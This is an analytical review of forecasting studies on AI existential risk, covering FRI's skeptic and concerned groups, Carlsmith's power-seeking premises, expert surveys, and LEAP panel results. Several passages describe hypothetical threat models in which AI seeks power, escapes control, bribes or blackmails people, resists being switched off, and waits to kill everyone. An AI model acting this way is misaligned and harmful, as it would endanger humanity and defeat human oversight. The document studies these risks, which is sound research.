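To find out why the skeptics expected such a long wait after powerful AI, FRI read their written reasons and called three of the skeptics. Some argued that the remaining 5% of tasks might include the most important ones, and compared this to self-driving cars, where the last few problems have been hard to solve. AI's physical skills might also lag far behind its thinking, and it would need those skills to control physical resources. Two skeptics doubted that AI could learn much more from text, and said they would change their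 view of its progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

These are good reasons to expect a delay of decades, but it is harder to see how they justify expecting one of centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap among its open questions. The question's wording may explain part of the gap. A commenter on the institute's summary asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served them well, or slowly turned themselves into artificial intelligences. Some skeptics thought people and AI might gradually merge, and anyone who expects that could answer "never" and still expect AI to become enormously powerful.

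Displacement would not necessarily be a disaster. The concerned group's median year for displacement was 2045, but all except one of its members ended the study thinking humanity would more likely than not avoid an existential catastrophe by 2100.

### Severe harm over a thousand years

The survey then asked about a group of severe harms: extinction caused by AI (through misuse, deliberately or by accident), the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 in the median country. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

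| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. The ratio of the two groups' odds is about 1.6, compared with about 210 for existential catastrophe by 2100.

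The skeptics' median forecasts of the risk rise to 12 percentage points in the 22nd century, then fall to about 2.4 points per century. So the skeptics also seem to expect an especially dangerous period, but a later one, although Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as spreading the risk more evenly over the thousand years. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake gave a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 4% chance of extinction by 2200.

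The agreement over a thousand years is weaker than it looks, because the two groups may have had different harms in mind. For outcomes before 2100, the survey asked about each one separately:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
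| AI, or people using it, halves the population without causing extinction | 5% | 1% |
| People use AI to make life very bad | 2% | 4% |
| AI makes life very bad without people intending it | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and life is very good (above 8 out of 10) | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and life is middling (4 to 8 out of 10) | 10% | 25.5% |

The median forecasts for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the skeptics. Those for the three harms short of extinction add up to 8% and 7.5%. Adding medians is a rough method, but it suggests that the groups expected about the same amount of lesser harm this century and that their disagreement was almost entirely about extinction. FRI did not ask for the same breakdown after 2100. Much of the skeptics' later risk could come from surveillance states and misery, so it isn't safe to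 conclude that they expect the same catastrophe as the concerned group but a century or two later.

The concerned participants also thought a very good life with powerful AI was almost three times as likely as the skeptics did. The skeptics mostly expected something between the best and worst outcomes.

### Four sources of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute to four questions: how soon AI will far exceed humans in everything that matters, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

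On timing, the skeptics' best argument was that new technology takes a long time to get from the laboratory into use across the economy. Quentin, from the concerned group, called this the most interesting and helpful point the skeptics had made. The concerned group's best reply was that AI able to do research would speed up the development of better AI, so the pace of earlier technologies would be a poor guide. Such an AI might not need robots, because it could act through computers or bribe and blackmail people. This weakens the skeptics' argument, because an AI would not have to spread through the whole economy before it became dangerous.

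The two groups' forecasts of very fast economic growth did not overlap. The lowest chance anyone in the concerned group gave to world output growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 15%, and the highest among the skeptics was 11.2%. But agreeing on growth would not have settled their disagreement about the risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no connection. If such growth occurred, Vincent, from the concerned group, would raise the estimated risk to 60%, because AI that transforms the economy is probably powerful enough to end the world. Stella, from the same group, would lower it to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so growth that fast would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

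The skeptics' best argument about goals was that very few of the countless goals an AI could have require killing every human. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would call that high. The concerned participants replied with the argument from instrumental convergence, that an AI would have a reason to kill people whatever its goal, because they use resources and could interfere with it. Stella added that building cautious AI with limited aims would not be enough, because someone would eventually build an AI with unlimited aims, and a system that is safe only because it can do little would be unable to stop it.

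That answers the skeptics' point about how few goals require extinction, but Kim, a skeptic, raised a harder objection. As an AI grows more powerful, it becomes more likely to succeed at getting rid of people but has less need to. Xander, from the concerned group, argued that an AI would want Earth's resources most at the start of its expansion, when it had the fewest resources. This answers Kim only if the AI is already strong enough to win at that stage. Kim's objection doesn't apply to an AI that kills people as a side effect, but the concerned group gave extinction by that route a median probability of 3%, compared with 12% for deliberate extinction, so most of the group's concern depends on AI having a reason to kill people.

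The XPT teams had argued that remote peoples would make it hard to kill everyone. Ike, a skeptic, added that rural Papua New Guinea alone has more than seven million people living at subsistence level. Pascal, from the concerned group, thought an AI could first spend years winning public support for changes that left very few people living out of reach.

Pascal then asked Flint, a skeptic, whether extinction would seem more likely if an AI could cause it with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint agreed that it would. Pascal would also have changed position if convinced that extinction would always be difficult for an AI. The difficulty therefore mattered to both of them, and this part of their disagreement was largely about how powerful AI would become and how soon. Pascal thought that 30 years of 15% annual growth, which would make the world economy about 66 times larger, would probably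 not be enough for an AI to cause extinction with so small a share of its resources. Growth of 30% a year would make the economy about 2,600 times larger, and Pascal thought that fairly likely to be enough.

The difficulty of killing the last survivors cannot explain the whole gap, because the groups' median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity were still 32% and 1%. Hank, a skeptic, thought deaths on that scale were four to five times as likely as extinction, because a failed crop or a weapon that destroyed electronics could bring down civilisation even if no AI had that goal. Pascal thought the two probabilities were much closer, because an AI able to kill 60% of people would be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone.

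James compared society to an immune system and thought early harm from AI would make people fight back, so evidence of harm alone would not raise James's forecast. James also thought that people do more about a danger the more they worry about it, and was optimistic partly because safety researchers were so alarmed. Riley's best counterargument was that a company may accept a small chance of catastrophe for a much larger chance of wealth, because it keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger. Riley also argued that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

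### Does extinction or survival need many things to go right?

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over the number of steps to extinction. Teshi, a concerned participant, used "default-success" for the skeptics' habit of assuming survival and "default-failure" for the concerned side's habit of assuming disaster.

Suppose extinction takes five steps. People build a far-superhuman AI, it develops dangerous goals, it escapes control, society fails to stop it, and it kills everyone. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is

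0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%

If each step has a 30% chance, the combined probability is 0.24%. These figures happen to be close to the two groups' final medians of 20% and 0.12%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore produce a roughly 83-fold difference in the combined probability.

Listing the steps to survival gives a very different answer. If humanity needs five things to go right and each has a 70% chance, its chance of surviving is 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of extinction. The same 70% can support a low or a high forecast of extinction, depending on whether someone lists the steps to extinction or the steps to survival.

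To justify its list, each side has to show something that arithmetic alone can't settle. The skeptics have to show that every step is necessary, so that blocking any one of them prevents extinction. The concerned group has to show that there are several separate routes to disaster, so that people have to block them all. Both can be partly right, because extinction may require society to lose control of an AI, but society may have to keep control many times. If ten companies each had an independent 90% chance of controlling a dangerous system, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only about 35%.

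Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction gives too low an answer if people treat connected steps as independent. Suppose each of five steps looks 30% likely on its own, but the other four each become 70% likely once the first, the creation of a far-superhuman AI, has happened. The chance of all five is then 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 7.2%, about thirty times the 0.24% they would get by treating the steps as independent.

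### The premises of Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had set out the case for concern as six premises and given a probability for each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, to have superforecasters review his report. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and made a final round of forecasts in May 2023. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

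| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070 people can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to make such AI safe than to make unsafe AI that people still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
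| Disempowerment: they permanently take power from almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. But they were far more optimistic about what would happen if those premises held, with estimates that imply about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 25% for his. The largest part of that difference comes from disempowerment, which he thought was eight times as likely as they did.

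This is good evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts were low more because they expected people to contain dangerous AI than because they expected such AI never to exist. The 2023 skeptics relied more on the view that few AIs would have dangerous goals, but the two exercises used different questions, and an AI can seek power without wanting to kill everyone.

The last premise is mostly a matter of values, since it concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power for good. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith about that, the product of their probabilities would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

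Their median for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of the separate medians. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, so the gap doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts built up in steps, especially if forecasters find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. Good Judgment asked its reviewers about this problem, which some critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. The alignment researcher Nate Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. He reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

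In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and a 6% chance that, if it came by then, it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Like the 2023 skeptics, they took the danger more seriously over longer periods.

### What counts as an extraordinary claim

Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would soon end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving beside something more intelligent. Large mammals died out on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world.

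Both sides argued from history but chose different comparisons. Evidence about a comparison can still matter to someone who accepts it. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had expected. The same discovery would mean little to a skeptic who never thought AI resembled a new species.

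The two sides also disagreed about how far to trust theory. Skeptics wanted demonstrations, and Gus said he had learned to be very suspicious of thought experiments from discussing them at college. Stella, who was on the concerned side, conceded that long arguments built on vague concepts are often wrong. But Wesley, who was also concerned, thought the basic case was simple: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

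The skeptics' caution is reasonable, because forecasters who rely on one big theory have a poor record. But the first convincing demonstration of danger could come too late to act on. This would be a serious objection if dangerous AI gave no earlier warning signs, and participants disagreed about whether there would be any.

In a call with Blake, Wesley compared humanity to the driver of an accelerating car with no working brakes. Wesley argued that the lack of a crash so far was a poor reason to expect a safe journey. Blake accepted that the car might crash, but thought that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash within a particular tenth of a mile. Blake argued that the world was so complex that events would probably not follow anyone's theory.

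Blake didn't rule out AI far more capable than humans, and doubted that anyone would invent adequate safeguards in time. Wesley asked why, if events were so complex and hard to predict, almost all the unforeseen outcomes would be good. Blake had no full answer, but Wesley's argument also has a gap. Wesley pointed out that most random arrangements of the world's atoms contain no living humans, but the future starts from a world with eight billion people who are trying to stay alive. Complexity makes any one story about the future less likely, but it doesn't show whether the stories nobody has thought of are mostly good or mostly bad.

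Wesley thought forecasting questions could not resolve most of their disagreements. Both wanted to keep talking, and neither seems to have badly misunderstood the other.

### The same division elsewhere

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found a similar split in debates about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It used several language models to break speakers' arguments into definitions, facts, claims about causes and moral values. The speakers' differences over existential risk came mainly from their beliefs about causes, especially about whether complex systems behave as designed or develop behaviour of their own. Moral values mattered little. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the finding fits the 2023 study, where many skeptics also considered a 1% risk alarmingly high.

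"Design" and "emergence" don't match the two sides perfectly, though. Blake expected the world to behave in ways nobody had planned and saw this as a reason to doubt the case for catastrophe.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is a common name for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe), Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and the other expected it to become an agent that has its own drives and may be impossible to control. But 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

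Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements. Safety researchers averaged 3.7 on whether advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while academics and people in industry both averaged about 3.4. The groups differed much more on whether humans could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, with safety researchers averaging 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. As with Carlsmith and the superforecasters, the larger disagreement was about what humans could do once an AI had dangerous tendencies.

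That comparison probably rests on only seven safety researchers, because every average given for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

The least concerned respondents also knew least about AI safety. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, a central argument for concern. In its results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little, so the two figures cannot both be right. On either figure, most respondents did not know the argument.

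Field suggests that communication about AI safety should begin with its basic concepts. That might change some minds among AI researchers in general, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for the 2023 skeptics' doubts, since they knew about instrumental convergence and were not persuaded by it.

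## How the 2022 forecasts scored on events up to mid-2025

One way to choose between two groups that read history differently is to check which has predicted events better so far. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this for the XPT in September 2025. It counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates, and 38 of the 172 had known answers by the middle of 2025. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and the forecasts on them all looked less than three years ahead.

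### Putting different questions on one scale

Some questions asked for a probability and others for a quantity, such as a price. An error in dollars can't be averaged with an error in probability, so FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A standardised score is usually calculated as

*z* = (*s* − *m*) / σ

where *s* is one person's score, *m* is the typical score and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's scores. Suppose forecasts of a price miss by $3 on average, with a standard deviation of $1, and Ines misses by $2. She is one standard deviation better than average. On a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and she scores 0.20. She is again one standard deviation better than average, so her two results can count equally.

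This kind of score compares forecasters with each other. If everyone misses badly in the same direction, the person who misses least still gets a good score.

### Equal accuracy overall

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least accurate XPT groups | 0.18 | 57th and 50th |
| Median XPT participant and the educated public | 1.82 | 50th and 3rd |
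| Median of all forecasts and a typical individual | about 1 | 84th and 50th |

(The percentiles assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Even the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was small enough to be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than the public, so the questions were hard enough to separate skilled from unskilled forecasters.

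*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an earlier review, found it unclear whether good general forecasters beat experts in the experts' own fields, and cited a lack of data. The XPT adds some data, but the answer is still unclear.

Superforecasters might have done better under their usual conditions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection to a different FRI study, which used forecasts they had made mostly alone in July 2024 and hardly updated. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The objection applies only partly to the XPT, where participants debated in teams for months but could not update after October 2022. Frequent updating was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy in the original Good Judgment tournaments, so the XPT removed one of the superforecasters' main advantages. But people who have to act on a forecast for 2100 can't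 wait for later updates either.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the trend algorithm.

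Medians help because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but they don't remove a mistake that most people make. The extinction forecasts are usually quoted as medians, so they could still be skewed if most superforecasters, or most AI experts, share a mistaken assumption about AI.

The success of the no-change algorithm also shows the limits of what a good short-run record can prove. An algorithm that always predicts no change would put the chance of human extinction at zero every year, and it would have a perfect record until extinction happened. Forecasters who expect little to change will look good in quiet periods, whether or not they can recognise the approach of an unusual event.

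### Both groups underestimated AI

The groups were less evenly matched on the AI questions. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The experts here are the domain experts, in this case AI specialists.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
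| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

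The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030, five years too late. On the yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts' 8.6% gets 1.67. Both are close to the worst possible score of 2, although the experts thought the event almost four times as likely. A logarithmic rule would separate the two forecasts more clearly.

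The Olympiad result may deserve a little less weight than the others. Forecasters were predicting when AI would win gold, so the question could be resolved by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. If every system had failed that July, the question would have stayed open, and the superforecasters would have got no credit yet for expecting a later date. Scoring such questions as soon as they resolve therefore favours people who expected early dates. FRI could avoid this by scoring everyone on whether the event had happened by a fixed date.

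Participants may have underestimated AI because they expected inputs such as spending to grow slowly. *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from the research organisation Epoch. Epoch put the yearly growth in spending on the largest AI experiments at between 34% and 91.4%. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11%, and the range for all the tournament's experts was 5.7% to 19.5%. Spending that grows 34% a year doubles in less than two and a half years, compared with more than six and a half years at 11%.

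The forecasts also differed from Epoch's estimates of algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing needed to get the same result. Epoch's estimates imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 a year, while the superforecasters forecast 1.2 to 1.6 and the experts 1.4 to 1.7. Epoch's figures are also only estimates, and some of the tournament's questions ran to 2050, by which time participants may have expected growth to slow. Still, anyone who expected spending to grow and algorithms to improve this slowly would probably have expected lower benchmark scores.

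### Both groups overestimated climate technology

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes for the superforecasters and 600,000 for the experts, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

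Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. AI changed quickly and the climate technologies did not, so the same tendency made experts look better on AI and worse on climate. If specialists generally expect too much from technologies they know well, the AI experts may have come closer for reasons that had little to do with understanding AI.

Two fields are too few to establish a general tendency, and the AI and climate experts were different people. Tetlock's older forecasts on nuclear weapons are also a counterexample, since specialists expected less proliferation than non-specialists and were more accurate. But the climate results make it risky to single out the AI questions afterwards and conclude that experts are better forecasters.

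### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would help people decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. It ranked the participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions, divided them into four groups and compared each group's median risk forecasts for 2100. It found no pattern across the groups, and the correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

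The most accurate participants gave neither higher nor lower estimates of AI risk than the rest, so there is no sign that good judgment about world events led people toward either view. The early scores therefore give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction or the AI experts' 3%.

This result partly follows from the two groups being about equally accurate. They disagreed by a factor of eight about extinction, but someone's accuracy is little help in guessing which group they belonged to. A correlation could still have appeared within each group, for example if the more accurate superforecasters had been more worried than the less accurate ones.

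A real correlation could also be hidden by noise. FRI had only 38 questions, well short of the hundred or so that it may take to tell skill from luck. If *R* is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √*R*

If the true correlation between skill and risk forecasts were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, the observed correlation would be about 0.15. Around 111 people finished the tournament, so a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. FRI could therefore easily miss a moderate link like this, though it would be less likely to miss a strong one.

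People who predicted events well were no less worried than anyone else. This also weakens the argument for giving low forecasts more trust, which relies on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report that the people who best predicted other participants' answers tended to give low forecasts. Defending that argument now requires evidence that skill at predicting others' opinions is a better guide to who is right about the year 2100 than skill at predicting events.

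### Do the AI results favour the experts?

The AI results in the table give some support to the experts. On all four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. How strongly the results support the experts depends on whether we treat the four as separate evidence.

If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

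Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress would then be more than 98% confident in the experts' view. But if all four results came from the same cause, such as language models improving faster than expected, they would be closer to a single piece of evidence with a ratio of about 2.8 (the geometric mean of the four). The person's confidence would then rise only to about 74%.

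The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because two of the four questions are about mathematics and a better language model would likely improve results on all four. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that both groups were wrong, which the low probabilities in the table make quite plausible.

Suppose we accept anyway that the superforecasters were too slow to expect powerful AI. Their answers to the survey after the XPT show how much this might matter. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by then. If one person held all three views, the risk without AGI by 2070 would have to be about 0.11%. Doubling the chance of AGI to 26% would raise the total to

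0.26 × 1% + 0.74 × 0.11% ≈ 0.34%

Even if superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate of the risk would rise only to 1%, half of what the AI experts in the same survey estimated without that assumption. Correcting a mistake about when AGI will arrive would therefore not make the two groups agree.

The skeptics in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI by 2100. Their doubts were about its goals, its ability to kill everyone and how people would respond, and a high score on a mathematics test is little evidence about any of these.

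The calculation leaves out a possible effect of rapid progress. Many skeptics were counting on society to notice the danger and respond to it, and rapid progress leaves less time for that. A superforecaster who accepted this might raise the 1% as well as the chance of AGI. The resolved questions can show that AI improved faster than participants expected, but not how quickly governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system.

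### What the 2030 questions could add

Many more XPT questions resolve in 2030. Question 51, one of the most relevant to AI, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

A yes would favour the experts' view by a factor of nine. A no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 (0.99 / 0.91), because both groups expected that answer. The result also depends on what Bostrom counts as AGI. This gives FRI a definite way to resolve the question, but his definition could be stricter or looser than the forecasters had in mind.

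Other AI questions cover the date when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear, future US spending on computer research and development, the future share of US output from software and information services, and the future size of the labour force in rich countries. These measure effects outside the laboratory, so they could help test the skeptics' argument that new technology spreads slowly through the economy. But they may do little to settle the argument about extinction, since most participants in the 2023 study said that US growth of 4% a year would not change their estimates of risk.

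The climate questions cover global temperature, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, carbon capture from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Their outcomes will show whether experts still expect too much of new technology over a longer period. If so, it would strengthen the case that their AI forecasts came closer because AI happened to move fast.

Some questions about risk also resolve in 2030, including one on the use of nuclear weapons with significant casualties, but they will be less useful for choosing between the groups. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so the answer cannot favour either by much. The AI experts gave only a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If no such catastrophe happens, that will favour the superforecasters by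 about a third of one percent (0.9999 / 0.9965).

The larger benefit may be a better measure of skill. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out whether people who were accurate over two years are also accurate over five to eight, and whether those who do well over the longer period have different views on existential risk. In the invented example above, doubling the number of resolved questions would raise the share of variation due to skill from 25% to 40%, if the new questions measured the same skill equally well. The expected correlation would then rise from 0.15 to 0.19, just enough to be statistically significant in a group of 111.

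If the same people do well over both periods, short-run records would deserve more weight in judging forecasts for the 2030s. Otherwise, even an excellent record on questions that resolve within two years would be a poor reason to trust someone's forecast for 2100.

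## New panels and the 2030 questions in the light of events since 2025

In June 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI can ask the same people a question more than once and see whether events have brought the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement without any attempt at persuasion.

### Who is on the new panel

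*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves, which covered general AI progress, AI in science, and how people adopt AI. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, far less time than XPT participants spent on their forecasts. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title in the original IARPA tournaments, and the others had very accurate records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

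The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of the experts worked at policy think tanks (97) or were economists (60), and the rest were computer scientists (63) or worked in industry (57). The XPT had only 32 AI experts, and FRI had found some of the XPT's experts through groups that work on existential risk. If LEAP's experts give different forecasts from the XPT's, the only reason may be that the two groups were made up of different kinds of people.

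### Superforecasters are no longer the slower group

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. These are the main results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most LEAP panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
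| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

(All figures are medians.)

LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The years in the table are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI has arrived. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for the experts, and by 2047 for the superforecasters.

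After the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. In LEAP, the figure was about 40% by 2047. LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, and the two samples may share few people, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The eight-hour question uses a benchmark from METR, the evaluator named in the best shared crux of 2023. METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. When the survey opened, the longest tasks at which any AI succeeded 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached three hours and six minutes. So about four-fifths of the growth that both groups expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed. Reaching eight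 hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, so the experts' forecast of 2030 looks late unless progress slows a great deal.

The clearest sign of movement comes from a question that FRI asked twice, nine months apart. It uses the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved about twice as far.

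The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, but that experts expected more progress where they differed. This is closer agreement than the groups reached on extinction after months of paid argument, though on a different subject.

Although superforecasters expected more of AI, they were more optimistic than experts about its effects. About 70% of them thought AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. A person can hold that view and still see a real chance of extinction, so these answers are weak evidence of how likely each group thinks extinction is. They do show that people who agree about how powerful AI will become can still disagree about whether that is good.

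### The new forecasts of catastrophe

In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe as the XPT defined it, killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians on this question only for the experts and reports no question about extinction, so it cannot show whether the eightfold gap of 2022 has grown or shrunk.

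The experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows their answers beside the XPT's forecasts, which did not depend on a scenario.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
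| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio of the odds, rapid to slow | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The slow-progress forecast for 2100 is close to what superforecasters said in 2022, and the rapid-progress forecast is close to what AI experts said. Different expectations about the speed of progress could account for a gap that large between the XPT's two groups only if each group was nearly certain of its own scenario.

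Suppose Anna and Ben both accept LEAP's figures and, for simplicity, think only these two worlds are possible. Anna gives rapid progress a 20% chance and Ben gives it 50%. Anna's overall forecast for 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%, and Ben's is 6%. His odds are only about 1.7 times hers, while the XPT groups' odds of catastrophe differed by a factor of 6.3. Most of that gap would have to come from what people think happens once powerful AI exists, which is also where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith.

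In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panels agreed that faster progress adds to the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would make governments act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), argues that even LEAP's slow scenario describes something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If so, people who expected much less progress had no scenario that matched their view, and the forecasts for the slow scenario do not show how safe the world would be if AI stalled.

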